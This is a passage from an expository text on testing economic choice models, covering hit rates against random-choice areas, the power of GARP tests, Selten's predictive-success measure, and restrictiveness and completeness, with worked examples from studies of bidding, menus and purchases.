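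To check whether these differences depended on a few odd choices, the study drew 1,000 random subsamples of 25 choices from each person's 50 and recalculated both gaps. The difference between the gaps was significant at the 1 per cent level for all but 14 people, which is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on a few choices. But every subsample comes from the same session, so the check doesn't show whether someone would behave the same way a month later.

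The second gap could still reflect the flexibility of the wider class. To test this, the study compared real participants with simulated people who chose at random but had the same scores under equal probabilities. Allowing unknown probabilities to matter raised the real participants' scores more than the simulated ones' at every level of consistency. In a companion experiment where 168 people knew all three probabilities, the loss from imposing expected utility was only about a fifth of the loss from more basic inconsistencies. Together, these comparisons are fairly strong evidence that many participants reacted to the unknown probabilities.

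### Bidders who are still learning

Sometimes we expect mistakes because people are learning. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) studied advertisers who bid repeatedly for space beside search results. An advertiser knows what a click is worth to them, but the researcher doesn't. The researchers assumed that advertisers learned well enough to have little regret, rather than that every bid was optimal. Little regret means that no single fixed bid would have earned an advertiser much more than the bids they made.

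Let v be the value of a click and ε the level of regret. The pair (v, ε) is rationalisable if, for every fixed bid b′,

average payoff from the actual bids ≥ average payoff from always bidding b′ − ε,

with the other advertisers' bids unchanged. The rationalisable set contains all such pairs. Suppose an advertiser could have made the same low or high bid every day:

| Bids | Clicks per day | Cost per day | Payoff per day |
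|---|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 10 | 30 | 10v − 30 |
| Always low | 6 | 6 | 6v − 6 |
| Always high | 14 | 48 | 14v − 48 |

Always bidding low would have earned 24 − 4v more than the actual bids, and always bidding high would have earned 4v − 18 more. The regret must be at least as large as both. If we allow a regret of 5 a day, v can be anything from 4.75 to 5.75. Allowing more regret admits more values, and even v = 1 fits if the regret is 20. Every sequence of bids therefore fits some pair of v and regret, so a non-empty set isn't evidence for the model. The smallest regret in the set measures how far the model falls short, and here it is 3, at v = 5.25.

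*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) estimates v as the value with the smallest regret. Nekipelov and colleagues minimised regret relative to the advertiser's value, which makes large and small advertisers easier to compare.

Learning theory can also suggest how much regret to tolerate. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a standard algorithm that favours actions that would have earned high payoffs so far. If each payoff lies between 0 and h, there are k possible actions and the algorithm plays n rounds, its expected regret per round is at most 2h√(ln k / n). With ten possible bids, that is 9.6 per cent of h after 1,000 rounds and 3 per cent after 10,000. Unlike 0.95, this bound is calculated from the problem the bidder faces. However, it assumes that the bidder finds out what every bid would have earned, so it may be too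 strict for advertisers who see only their own results.

In data from Microsoft's auctions, Nekipelov and colleagues found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40 per cent below their estimated value. Part of each advertiser's account had almost no regret, but a larger part had regret well above zero. They interpret the high regret as a sign that advertisers were still learning how to bid there. That is plausible, but the method assumes that a click's value to an advertiser stays constant, so a value that changed over time could also produce high regret.

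### How much random choice a model can account for

For models with random choice, Apesteguia and Ballester (2020), in *Separating predicted randomness from residual behavior*, propose measuring the largest fraction of the data that the model could have produced. They split the observed choice frequencies into two parts:

observed frequencies = m × the model's probabilities + (1 − m) × leftover frequencies.

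The choices the model leaves unexplained can follow any pattern, but their frequencies can't be negative. So m, the fraction of choices the model explains, can't exceed the observed frequency divided by the predicted probability for any option on any menu. To find the largest possible m, we take the smallest of these ratios for each parameter setting, then choose the setting where that smallest ratio is largest.

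The logit rule always gives the better of two options at least an even chance. If Ana takes the better option in only 20 of 100 choices, the share of her choices that the rule can account for, m, is therefore at most 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The 40 choices it can account for are split evenly between the two options, and in the other 60 she always takes the worse one.

Apesteguia and Ballester applied the measure to 87 people who chose between every pair of nine lotteries, pooling everyone's choices.

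| Model | Free numerical parameters | Maximal fraction |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking for everyone, no errors | 0 | 0.51 |
| One ranking, with random slips | 1 | 0.68 |
| Logit rule | 8 | 0.74 |
| A mix of attitudes to risk | up to 29 | 0.78 |

The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because a single ranking would have scored 0.5 even if everyone had tossed a coin and every pair had split exactly in half. A single ranking predicts that everyone makes the same choice from each pair, so its score can't exceed the larger share in the most evenly divided pair, which here split 51 to 49. The model with random slips and the logit rule both include every single ranking as a special case, so they had to score at least 0.51. The mix of attitudes to risk could have scored lower, because it uses only 30 rankings that fit a standard formula for risk aversion, and the best single ranking isn't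 one of them. But it also has the most parameters.

The Houtman and Maks index for the same ranking is 0.66. It allows dropping a different share of choices from each pair, whereas the maximal fraction requires dropping the same share from every pair. The maximal fraction is therefore sensitive to a single bad prediction, but this also helps show where the model fails. In one pair, 17 per cent of choices went to a lottery that nobody who prefers more money should take, so even a model that allows every possible attitude to risk can't account for more than 83 per cent of the data.

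### Finding the cause of a failure

A poor score can have several causes, and we can't identify the cause from the score alone. The easiest one to check is a parameter range that is too narrow, because we can start by removing the limits and rerunning the test on the same data. With no upper limit on d, a value of 1.15 explains Ana's choice of 90 in a year over 100 now. The wider range might only be accommodating an error, though, so we then need to ask her a new question. If d is 1.15, she should prefer 100 in a year to 110 now, and if she takes the 110 instead, the upper limit wasn't the problem.

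To find measurement errors, we can compare the data with a more accurate record, such as receipts, or ask the question again with the options clearly labelled. If someone recorded choice 4 the wrong way round, correcting it removes the failure without any change to the model. The size of the violation also helps us judge whether measurement error could explain it. For example, price errors of 2 per cent can't explain why a shopper ignored a bundle that was 20 per cent cheaper.

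We can detect unstable preferences by asking the same questions on different days. If Ana's answers agree within each day but change between days, and a different d fits each day, her patience has probably changed. If her answers vary within one session, she is more likely to be making random slips. Shorter records are easier to explain, so we should compare the split by day with random splits of the same size.

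Testing for a missing option or motive requires an experiment that changes only the suspected cause. If Ana took the 90 because she wanted the money out of reach for a year, she should prefer 100 now in an account that she can't open until then. We can test for a missing option by adding it to the menu. If we suspect that Ana compares our offers with what a savings account would pay, we can offer the account too and see whether she chooses it.

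The model is the most likely cause of the failure when the records are accurate, people repeat their answers, and neither widening the parameter range nor changing the options removes the failure. No value of d explains both Ana's first and third choices. If she gives the same answers next month, and also becomes more patient in other questions once both payments are delayed, ordinary discounting is probably wrong for her and present bias is worth testing on new choices.

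With enough repeated choices, the leftover frequencies can help researchers decide what to try next. Apesteguia and Ballester point out that if these frequencies are spread evenly over the options the model ranks below the best one, random slips are a natural explanation. If they follow a second ranking, the data may come from two groups of people, or from one person with two sets of preferences.

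## Comparing the share explained with the share expected by chance

To judge a hit rate, we need to know how often the model would explain choices that people made at random. A researcher can find out in four steps:

1. Test each person's data set and record the share that pass. This is the hit rate, r.
2. Run the same test on every data set that the questions allow, or on a large random sample of them. The share that pass is the area, a.
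3. Combine the two numbers, usually by subtracting the area from the hit rate.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for the result.

The power of the test is 1 − a, the chance that random choices fail it. The area a depends on the questions as well as the model, so a researcher has to recalculate it for every experiment. The researcher must also use the same parameter range and tolerance for small failures when calculating the area and the hit rate, because a wider range or a looser tolerance raises both.

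### Counting every possible data set

When there are only a few options, we can count the data sets exactly. The commuter with three routes, described in the section on testing, has 24 possible data sets. Rational choice explains 6 of them, shortlisting 12 and limited attention all 24, so their areas are 25, 50 and 100 per cent.

The count for rational choice is the number of strict rankings. The count for shortlisting builds on the eight ways to choose from the three pairs. In six of them, one route beats both of the others, and the Expansion condition then requires the commuter to take that route from the full menu. This gives six data sets, the same ones that rational choice explains. In the other two, the choices form a cycle, so no route beats both of the others. The conditions for shortlisting then allow any choice from the full menu, which gives another 2 × 3 = 6 data sets.

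The limited-attention model fails to explain the choices only if the comparisons we learn from removing rejected routes form a cycle. With three routes, we can learn comparisons only from the full menu, because removing the rejected route from a pair leaves just the chosen one. Every comparison then ranks the route chosen from the full menu above another route, so there can't be a cycle.

Suppose we test 100 commuters and find that rational choice explains 60 of them, shortlisting explains 70 and limited attention explains all 100. Subtracting each model's area (25%, 50% and 100%) leaves 35, 20 and 0 percentage points. Limited attention scores zero because it would have explained every commuter whatever they chose.

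### Adding more options

The areas fall quickly as the number of options grows. With four options there are 20,736 possible data sets. Giarlotta and colleagues grouped data sets that differ only in the names of the options into types. Each type covers 24 data sets, so there are 864 types. Rational choice explains 1 of them, shortlisting explains 11, and limited attention explains 324.

| Options | Possible data sets | Rational choice | Shortlisting | Limited attention |
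|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 20,736 | 0.12% | 1.3% | 37.5% |

They also proved that the share explained by each of thirteen models, including these three, approaches zero as the number of options grows. The proof uses the fact that if any of these models explains someone's choices from every menu, it also explains their choices among any smaller set of the options.

Sixteen options arranged in a four-by-four square form eight groups of four, one for each row and column. Twelve more groups can be formed by taking one option from each row and column, chosen so that no two of the 20 groups share more than one option. No menu of two or more options then belongs to two groups, so a random chooser's answers in one group are independent of their answers in another. Limited attention can explain every choice only if it explains the choices within all 20 groups, and the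 chance of that is at most 0.375²⁰, or about three in a billion.

As Giarlotta and colleagues point out, this result assumes that we observe a choice from every menu. With 16 options there are 65,519 menus, and no participant will choose from that many. When choices from some menus are missing, the area can be far larger than the theorem implies. The experiment with five ponchos, discussed below, is an extreme case.

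### The power of a test with two budgets

For purchases, we can measure the area as a share of the budget line. In the tea and coffee example, the shopper spent 5 each week. Tea cost 2 and coffee cost 1 in the first week, and the prices swapped in the second. Suppose the shopper picks a random point on each budget line.

In the first week, a random shopper buys between 0 and 2.5 units of tea. The bundle would have been cheaper in the second week only if it contained more than 5/3 units of tea, which happens a third of the time. The second week's bundle would also have been cheaper in the first week a third of the time. GARP fails only when both happen, which is one time in nine. The area, meaning the share of random choices that satisfy GARP, is 88.9 per cent, so a hit rate of 90 per cent is barely better than chance.

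If the more expensive good costs p times as much as the cheaper one, and the prices swap in this way, a random shopper fails with probability 1/(1 + p)². Polisson (2012), in *Goods versus characteristics*, works through an example with prices of 7 and 6, where the chance of failing is 36/169, or 21.3 per cent. With only two goods and two budgets, the chance of failing is always below 25 per cent.

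Bringing the prices closer together therefore makes violations more likely, but each violation wastes less of the shopper's budget. The next table shows how often a random shopper fails when we count only violations that push Afriat's efficiency index below a threshold.

| Prices | Any violation | Index below 0.95 | Index below 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 11.1% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| 7 and 6 | 21.3% | 9.0% | 1.9% |

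With prices of 7 and 6, even the worst possible choices have an index of 0.857, so a researcher who accepts any index above 0.85 would pass every shopper.

Adding budgets increases the test's power only if the budgets cross. When one budget line lies inside another, no pair of choices from the two can violate GARP. This is a common problem with household surveys, because incomes tend to rise from year to year while relative prices change little. Beatty and Crawford (2011) point out in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?* that when purchases pass the test, it is hard to tell whether this is a triumph for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". They applied the difference between hit rate and area to a panel of households and concluded that this measure can radically change our view of how well economic theory performs. If a survey's budgets rarely cross,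 its area is close to 100 per cent, so even a hit rate close to 100 per cent gives a score near zero.

### Choosing the random benchmark

With many goods and budgets, working out the area by hand is impractical, so researchers estimate it by simulation. The standard method comes from Bronars (1987), *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*. Researchers keep the budgets that people faced, draw a random bundle from each one to create a simulated shopper, and run the test on those choices. They repeat this thousands of times and take the share of simulated shoppers who pass as the area.

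The comparison's weak point is that "random" choice can be defined in several ways. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, describe three versions of the simulation. The most common draws bundles uniformly from the budget line. Another draws random budget shares that average one half for each good when there are two goods. The last centres the random shares on people's actual average shares.

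Andreoni and colleagues applied all three to two experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and someone else, and 91 per cent satisfied GARP. In the other, they traded off the size of a prize against the probability of winning it, and 56 per cent did. From the failure rates they report, we can calculate the area and subtract it from the hit rate:

| Random benchmark | Sharing money: area | Sharing money: difference | Prizes: area | Prizes: difference |
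|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the budget line | 25% | 66 points | 9% | 47 points |
| Random shares, average of one half | 41% | 50 points | 20% | 36 points |
| Random shares, centred on the observed average | 56% | 35 points | 14% | 42 points |

Utility maximisation does better in the sharing experiment under the first two benchmarks and better in the prize experiment under the third. The order also depends on the tolerance. If we use uniform draws but accept an efficiency index of 0.95, the differences become 57 points for sharing and 66 for prizes, which again puts the prize experiment ahead.

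A benchmark can also make a model look far more demanding than it is. Polisson compared two models of how British households buy milk. The goods model assumes that people have preferences over the kinds of milk themselves, while the characteristics model assumes that they care only about what the milk contains, such as its nutrients. With three kinds of milk and two nutrients, the characteristics model normally implies that a household buys at most two kinds, because some combination of two provides the nutrients at least as cheaply as all three.

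A uniform draw from the budget almost always includes some of every kind of milk. Nearly every simulated household therefore fails the characteristics model, so the model's area, the share of simulated households it explains, is close to zero. But most real households don't buy every kind, and we can predict that without a theory of nutrients. Polisson found that the characteristics model scored better than the goods model on average, but its advantage came entirely from predicting that households would buy fewer kinds of milk.

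### Drawing from what people actually chose

We can make the benchmark more realistic by drawing from observed choices. For each budget, we pool everyone's bundles, then build an artificial shopper by picking one bundle at random from each pool.

Suppose half the shoppers in the tea and coffee example buy mostly tea in both weeks and half buy mostly coffee in both weeks. All of them satisfy GARP, but a quarter of the artificial shoppers violate it by buying mostly tea when tea is expensive and mostly coffee when coffee is expensive. The power is therefore 25 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for uniform draws. If instead everyone buys mostly whichever drink is cheaper, no combination of their choices violates GARP, so the power is zero. Andreoni and colleagues use a similar pair of examples to show that resampling can give either more or less power than a uniform simulation.

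A power of zero means that no combination of these particular choices could have revealed a violation, but a population of careless shoppers might still have failed the test. A budget line that gave people many chances to choose badly counts as having no power here because nobody did. When a model is true and people respond strongly to prices, resampling copies their good choices into the benchmark and can make the test look weak.

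Resampling can also exaggerate the power, because it ignores the stability of people's tastes. A tea drinker is unlikely to turn into a coffee drinker a week later. Andreoni and colleagues therefore suggest a weighted version, which is more likely to combine the choices of people who behaved similarly on the other budgets. If we combine tea drinkers only with other tea drinkers, the power in the example falls from 25 per cent to zero. The researcher has to decide how similar two people must be, and there is no generally correct answer. A very strict rule reproduces the violations in the original data, and a very loose one is equivalent to the unweighted method.

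### Power after seeing one person's choices

Even when everyone answers the same questions, the test can be harder for some people than for others. *What Can Be Learned from Behavior?* (Boccardi, 2017) gives an example with two menus, which we can apply to the commuter. One menu has routes A, B and C, and the other has only A and C. Someone choosing at random violates rational choice a third of the time, either by taking A from the full menu and C from the pair, or by taking C from the full menu and A from the pair.

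If the commuter takes B from the full menu, however, no choice from the pair can contradict the model. If they take A or C, a random choice from the pair contradicts it half the time. The power of one third is the average of zero for people who take B and one half for everyone else.

Suppose 80 of 100 commuters take B. They all pass, and if the other 20 choose at random from the pair, about 10 of them pass too. The hit rate is then 90 per cent and the area is 67 per cent, a difference of 23 points, even though nobody followed a ranking when choosing from the pair. The difference comes entirely from B's popularity, since the 20 people who could have failed passed only as often as we would expect by chance.

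An earlier paper, *Performance Analysis of Axiomatic Models* (Boccardi, 2015), makes the same objection to subtracting the area from the hit rate, since the area ignores which choices people made. Boccardi instead measures how precisely the model predicts choices we haven't yet observed. If someone takes A over B, three rankings of A, B and C remain. Under two of them the person will take A from the full menu, and under the third, C. As we observe more choices, fewer rankings remain and the predictions become more definite. When someone's choices leave many rankings possible, the model was easy to satisfy.

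### Combining the hit rate and the area

There are three common ways to combine the two numbers:

- **The difference,** r − a, runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when people pass as often as chance predicts.
- **The ratio,** r/a, is 1 when people pass as often as chance predicts and has no upper limit.
- **The normalised difference,** (r − a)/(1 − a), divides the difference by the highest value it could have with that area.

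Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, compared the two shares by asking which outcomes a theory should predict to get the highest score. Suppose an experiment has four possible outcomes, which occur 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent of the time. A theory can predict only the most common outcome, or also allow some of the others.

| Outcomes the theory allows | Hit rate | Area | Difference | Ratio | Normalised difference |
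|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 50% | 25% | 0.25 | **2.00** | 0.33 |
| Two most common | 80% | 50% | **0.30** | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| Three most common | 95% | 75% | 0.20 | 1.27 | **0.80** |
| All four | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | undefined |

The difference is highest when the theory allows every outcome that occurs more often than chance predicts, which here means more than 25 per cent of the time. The ratio is highest when the theory allows only the most common outcome, however many people it leaves unexplained. The normalised difference is highest when the theory excludes only the rarest outcome.

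Selten also derived the difference from a set of axioms, which Rojo Arjona, Fragiadakis and Kovaliukaite (2019) set out in *The Predictive Success of Theories of Strategic Thinking*:

- **Monotonicity.** The score rises with the hit rate and falls as the area grows.
- **Equivalence.** A theory that allows nothing and explains nobody gets the same score as one that allows everything and explains everybody.
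- **Aggregability.** If we pool two experiments, weighting their hit rates and areas by size, the pooled score is the average of the two scores with the same weights.

The third axiom implies that the score is a constant plus a multiple of r plus a multiple of a. The second requires the two multiples to cancel out when r and a are both 1, and the first requires the multiple of r to be positive. The score must therefore be a positive multiple of r − a, plus a constant. All such scores differ only in scale, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

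The ratio of hit rate to area breaks the third axiom. Suppose one experiment has a hit rate of 20 per cent and an area of 10 per cent, and another of equal size has 90 per cent for both. Their ratios are 2 and 1, which average 1.5. But the pooled hit rate is 55 per cent and the pooled area is 50 per cent, which gives a ratio of 1.1. The differences between hit rate and area are 0.1 and 0, and their average, 0.05, equals the pooled difference.

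This is a reasonable argument for using the difference to score a whole collection of experiments, but a weaker one for using it to judge how much evidence one person's pass provides for the model. If a model explains 10 per cent of people and 0.1 per cent of random choosers, the difference is only about 0.1, but people pass 100 times as often as random choosers. Reporting r and a separately lets readers calculate whichever score suits their purpose.

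Aggregability concerns separate experiments, and applying it to one person's separate choices can produce a misleading score. Rojo Arjona and colleagues give an example in which people choose a whole number from 1 to 10 on two occasions, and a theory predicts 6 and then 3. Half the people match only the first prediction, and the other half match only the second. On each occasion the hit rate is 50 per cent and the area is 10 per cent, so the average score is 0.4, even though the theory explains nobody's pair of choices. Treating each pair as one data set gives a hit rate of 0, an area of 1 per cent and a score of −0.01.

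Their own experiment shows that a low hit rate can still be good evidence for a model. They used a series of games to test models of strategic thinking, in which each player responds to less sophisticated opponents. If we allow choices that earn up to 10 per cent less than the best response, the most general of these models explains 35 per cent of people but only 0.18 per cent of random choosers. The difference is almost 35 percentage points, compared with about one point for the two-budget test, which had a hit rate of 90 per cent.

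### Confidence intervals

The hit rate comes from a sample of people, so it would vary if we repeated the experiment with others. When everyone answers the same questions, the area is a fixed number, and the hit rate is the only source of sampling error. With n people, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is

r − a ± 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n).

For the two-budget test, suppose 90 of 100 people satisfy GARP. This is 1.1 percentage points above the share expected by chance, and the interval for the difference runs from about −4.8 to 7.0. We would need around 2,800 people with the same hit rate for the interval to exclude zero. Adding a few budgets that cross in the right places would be much easier than recruiting that many people.

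We divide the margin of error by a for the ratio and by 1 − a for the normalised difference. If people face different budgets, each person has their own area. We can then score each person 1 for passing or 0 for failing, subtract their area, and calculate the average and its standard error in the usual way.

These intervals treat the area as known. When we estimate it by simulation, we also have to allow for simulation error, which matters most for the ratio when the area is tiny. The intervals also work poorly in small samples or when nearly everyone passes. If all 20 people in an experiment pass, the formula gives an interval of zero width, although the hit rate in the population could easily be 90 per cent.

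### Dresses and ponchos

Akgün and Gerasimou used the whole procedure to compare models of choice from menus. Their data come from two online experiments with members of Ravelry, a social network for knitters. In one, 277 people chose from four knitted dresses and saw all 11 possible menus. In the other, 336 people chose from five ponchos and saw 16 of the 26 possible menus, all except the ten with three ponchos.

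Rational choice explained every choice made by 195 people in the dress experiment and 169 in the poncho experiment. Akgün and Gerasimou set these people aside and tested the other models on the remaining 82 and 167. Besides shortlisting and limited attention, they tested the overwhelming choice model, in which a person who notices an item on a long menu also notices it on a shorter one. They simulated 10,000 random choosers for each experiment to estimate the areas.

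| Data and model | People explained | Random choosers explained | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresses, shortlisting | 4.9% | 1.2% | 3.7 points | 4.1 |
| Dresses, overwhelming choice | 62.2% | 34.7% | 27.5 points | 1.8 |
| Dresses, limited attention | 91.5% | 36.9% | 54.6 points | 2.5 |
| Ponchos, shortlisting | 9.6% | 0.3% | 9.3 points | 31.9 |
| Ponchos, overwhelming choice | 62.3% | 20.9% | 41.3 points | 3.0 |
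| Ponchos, limited attention | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 1.0 |

The simulated areas for the dresses are close to the exact counts by Giarlotta and colleagues, which are 1.3 per cent for shortlisting and 37.5 per cent for limited attention.

#### Why limited attention explains everyone

With all 26 menus of ponchos, the area for limited attention could not exceed 37.5 per cent, because the model would have to explain the choices among any four of the five ponchos. Leaving out the menus of three raised it to 100 per cent.

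We can see why by building a ranking that fits. The poncho the person chose from all five goes at the top. Next comes the one they chose from the four left when the first was missing, then the one they chose when only the second was missing, and so on. If the next poncho is already ranked, any unranked one can take its place. Limited attention with a ranking built this way can explain any set of choices from the menus of four and five. The choices between two ponchos could still contradict the model, but only through what the person would have noticed on menus of three. Akgün and Gerasimou's test does not apply the condition on attention to those menus.

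A stricter test would reject the pattern of poncho choices described in the section on testing. About one random chooser in fifty produces this pattern, so the true area is at most 98 per cent. An area of 98 per cent would still leave almost no room for the model to beat chance.

#### Which model comes first

In both experiments, a model of attention has the largest difference between the share explained and the share expected by chance, while shortlisting has the largest ratio. Shortlisting explains few people's choices, but its ratio is high because it explains hardly any random choosers.

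The ratio is unreliable in the dress experiment because the numbers are small. Shortlisting explained the choices of 4 of the 82 people, compared with about one expected by chance. If everyone had chosen at random, it would have explained the choices of four or more people about 2 per cent of the time, so there is some evidence for the model, but it rests on very few people.

For the ponchos, a stricter version of shortlisting, in which both criteria must be transitive, has the highest ratio of all, at 56.1. Akgün and Gerasimou give an interval of 55.2 to 57.0, but this is much too narrow, because they divide the margin of error by the square root of the area instead of by the area itself. Only 15 people and 16 of the 10,000 simulated choosers passed. Allowing for chance in both numbers, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 112. (Their intervals for the difference are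 also slightly too narrow, because they use the multiplier for 90 per cent confidence and label the result 95 per cent.)

Removing the rational people also affects the ranking. All three models include rational choice as a special case, so they also explain everyone whom Akgün and Gerasimou set aside. If we put those people back, the differences are:

| Model | Dresses, all 277 people | Ponchos, all 336 people |
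|---|---|---|
| Rational choice | 70 points | 50 points |
| Shortlisting | 71 points | 55 points |
| Overwhelming choice | 54 points | 60 points |
| Limited attention | 61 points | 0 points |

For the dresses, limited attention falls from first place to third, behind rational choice. It explains 75 more people than rational choice does, or 27 per cent of the total, but its area is 37 points larger. Both rankings are legitimate. The table of 82 people ranks the models by how well they describe those who aren't perfectly rational, while the table of 277 covers everyone.

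#### Mistakes or limited attention

Someone who fails the test for rational choice might be choosing rationally but making an occasional mistake. To compare this explanation with the others, Akgün and Gerasimou used the Houtman and Maks count to score each person's fit to each model. They scored the random choosers the same way, and kept a person's fit only if it was better than the cut-off for the bottom 2.5 per cent of random scores.

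| Model | Fits kept, dresses | Fits kept, ponchos |
|---|---|---|
| Rational choice, with mistakes | 68.3% | 79.6% |
| Shortlisting with transitive criteria | 5% | 64.6% |
| Shortlisting | 5% | 9.6% |
| Overwhelming choice | 0% | 0% |
| Limited attention | 0% | 0% |

For rational choice, 56 of the 82 people in the dress experiment were one choice away from a perfect fit, and 133 of the 167 in the poncho experiment were one or two choices away. The poncho figure for shortlisting with transitive criteria includes 93 people who were one choice away, but all other shortlisting figures in the table include only perfect fits.

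Limited attention has the largest difference between the share of the 82 people explained and the share expected by chance, but it doesn't convincingly explain any one person's choices. More than a third of random choosers pass, so one person's pass is weak evidence for the model. However, 75 passes out of 82 would be almost impossible if everyone chose at random.

But those 75 passes don't show that people overlook dresses, because the limited attention model can explain the choices of anyone who is rational apart from one mistake, provided we observe their choice from every menu. Suppose a person takes y from one menu when their ranking predicts m. Their choices can then reveal that y ranks above other options on that menu, and that m ranks above options that aren't on it. No choice reveals that any option ranks above y, so the comparisons can't form a cycle and the model fits.

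All 56 people who were one choice away from being rational therefore pass automatically. Limited attention explains 19 of the other 26, or 73 per cent. About 36 per cent of comparable random choosers would pass, so these 26 people clearly weren't choosing at random. They might have limited attention, or be rational people who made two or three mistakes.

The mistake explanation also identifies people's preferences more precisely. In the dress experiment, an average of 1.5 rankings give rational choice its best fit, and usually only one does. For people whose choices limited attention can explain, an average of 1,932 combinations of a ranking and an attention rule fit perfectly. Akgün and Gerasimou discard a combination if another with the same ranking lets the person notice at least as much on every menu and more on some, which reduces the average to about eight. The remaining combinations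 can still differ on which dress the person likes best.

### Putting the burden of proof on the model

For purchases, we can also ask whether each shopper's choices are more consistent than random ones would be. Most statistical tests assume that a shopper is rational and look for evidence against this. In *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2025) instead assume that the shopper chooses at random, and reject this assumption only if there is strong evidence that the shopper comes close to maximising utility.

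They define a random shopper as someone who draws the proportions of the goods they buy from some distribution, without looking at prices or income. The distribution can be anything, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between uniform draws and the alternatives. The test works as follows:

1. Calculate Afriat's efficiency index for the actual purchases.
2. Keep the budgets as they are, but shuffle the proportions among them. If the shopper bought two units of tea for every unit of coffee on Monday, they might now do so at Thursday's prices.
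3. Recalculate the index for every possible shuffle, or for a large random sample of shuffles.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an index at least as high as the real one.

If the shopper ignores prices, every shuffle was as likely as the purchases they made, so their real index should be typical of the shuffled ones. The false-positive rate is therefore correct however few purchases we observe.

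An earlier version of the paper, *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021), gives an example with nine purchases and an efficiency index of 0.984. Of the 362,880 possible shuffles, 2.49 per cent give an index at least as high, so the p-value is 0.0249. This is fairly good evidence against random choice but falls short of the 1 per cent level, even though most researchers would call an index of 0.984 close to perfect. In other data, the same index could be unremarkable. The test therefore replaces a fixed threshold such as 0.95 with one that depends on the budgets and the shopper's own purchases.

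Passing this test takes more data than satisfying GARP does. With three purchases there are only six shuffles, one of which leaves everything in place, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/6. A shopper needs at least four purchases to reach the 5 per cent level. In simulations with eight purchases of two goods, Cherchye and colleagues rejected random choice at the 10 per cent level for only 55 per cent of shoppers whose purchases satisfied GARP with an efficiency of 0.99. With 20 purchases, they rejected it for almost all.

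Failing to reject random choice doesn't show that someone is irrational. Suppose a shopper always buys one unit of milk for every two of tea, because they only like them together. Their choices maximise a utility function and so satisfy GARP. But they buy the same proportions at all prices, so shuffling changes nothing and the p-value is 1. Cherchye and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that more of any one good always makes the shopper better off. Without that assumption, no number of purchases could distinguish this shopper from someone who buys out of habit without looking at prices.

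## Measuring the flexibility of models with continuous parameters

The area, meaning the share of possible data sets that a model explains, measures flexibility well when people choose from short menus. It fails when people answer with numbers and the model is a formula with a few adjustable parameters.

Suppose we ask people what sum today is worth as much to them as 100 in one year, and as 100 in two years. Each pair of answers is a point in a square with sides of 100. If people value money linearly, a yearly discount factor d predicts answers of 100d and 100d². As d goes from 0 to 1, these predictions trace a curve through the square. A curve has no area, so someone answering at random has zero probability of landing exactly on it, and the model appears to be as strict as possible.

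The same is true of every formula with one parameter. Suppose a model predicts answers of 100t and 50 + 50 sin(100t), where t is between 0 and 1 and the sine is in radians. Its curve swings up and down about 16 times and passes within 5 of every point in the square. It would fit almost anyone's answers well, yet its area is zero. Asking more questions doesn't help. With 25 questions and three parameters, the predictions form a three-dimensional surface in a 25-dimensional space, which has no volume.

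Real people's choices hardly ever fall exactly on the curve either, so the hit rate is also close to zero and subtracting the area from it is uninformative.

### Using distance instead of a pass or fail

In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure how close a model comes to a data set instead of asking whether it fits exactly. They give the example of two models that each predict a pair of answers between 0 and 1. The first allows every pair in which the second answer is higher than the first. The other divides the square of possible pairs into a fine chessboard and allows only the black squares. Each model allows half of the square's area, but with the chessboard, every possible pair is close to one it allows. On their measure of restrictiveness, the first model scores about 0.30 and the chessboard about 0.02.

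Restrictiveness has a companion measure called completeness, which Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan proposed in 2022. Completeness uses real data:

completeness = (e_base − e_model) / (e_base − e_best)

Here e_model is the model's average prediction error after fitting, e_base is the error of a simple baseline, and e_best is the lowest error achievable from the same information. People answer the same question differently, so e_best is usually above zero. Completeness is 0 when the model predicts no better than the baseline and 1 when it predicts as well as possible. Researchers fit the model to some of the data and calculate the errors on the rest.

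Restrictiveness uses only synthetic behaviour. Let f be one synthetic set of answers, and let D(model, f) be the distance from f to the closest version of the model. Then

restrictiveness = average of D(model, f) / average of D(base, f).

A researcher calculates it as follows:

1. Choose the questions, the baseline and some minimal conditions that the synthetic answers must meet.
2. Draw many sets of answers at random from all those that meet the conditions.
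3. Fit the model to each set as if it were real, and record the remaining error.
4. Average these errors and divide by the baseline's average error on the same sets.

If the baseline is a special case of the model, the score lies between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means that the model can fit any behaviour, and a score of 1 means that it fits synthetic behaviour no better than the baseline.

We can use no discounting as the baseline for the two questions about money, which predicts an answer of 100 to both. At minimum, we require the second answer to be no higher than the first. The table shows three synthetic draws.

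| Synthetic answers | Best d | Model's prediction | Model's squared error | Baseline's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 60 | 0.78 | 78 and 61 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 70 and 10 | 0.52 | 52 and 27 | 614 | 9,000 |
| 40 and 35 | 0.50 | 50 and 25 | 200 | 7,825 |

The model's errors add up to 819 and the baseline's to 18,825, which gives a restrictiveness of 0.044. Over all the permitted pairs of answers, the model's restrictiveness is about 0.049. The winding curve's is below 0.004. Both models are very flexible even though they have zero area, and the winding curve is far more flexible than the other model.

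Now suppose the average real answers are 70 and 60. The best discount factor is 0.75, which predicts 75 and 57. The squared error is 39, compared with 2,500 for the baseline, so the model's completeness is about 0.98. Yet the model misses the obvious slowdown in discounting, from 30 per cent in the first year to 14 per cent in the second. Its high completeness is weak evidence for it, because with two questions and such a poor baseline, the model would reach about 0.95 on typical synthetic answers.

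### Prospect theory

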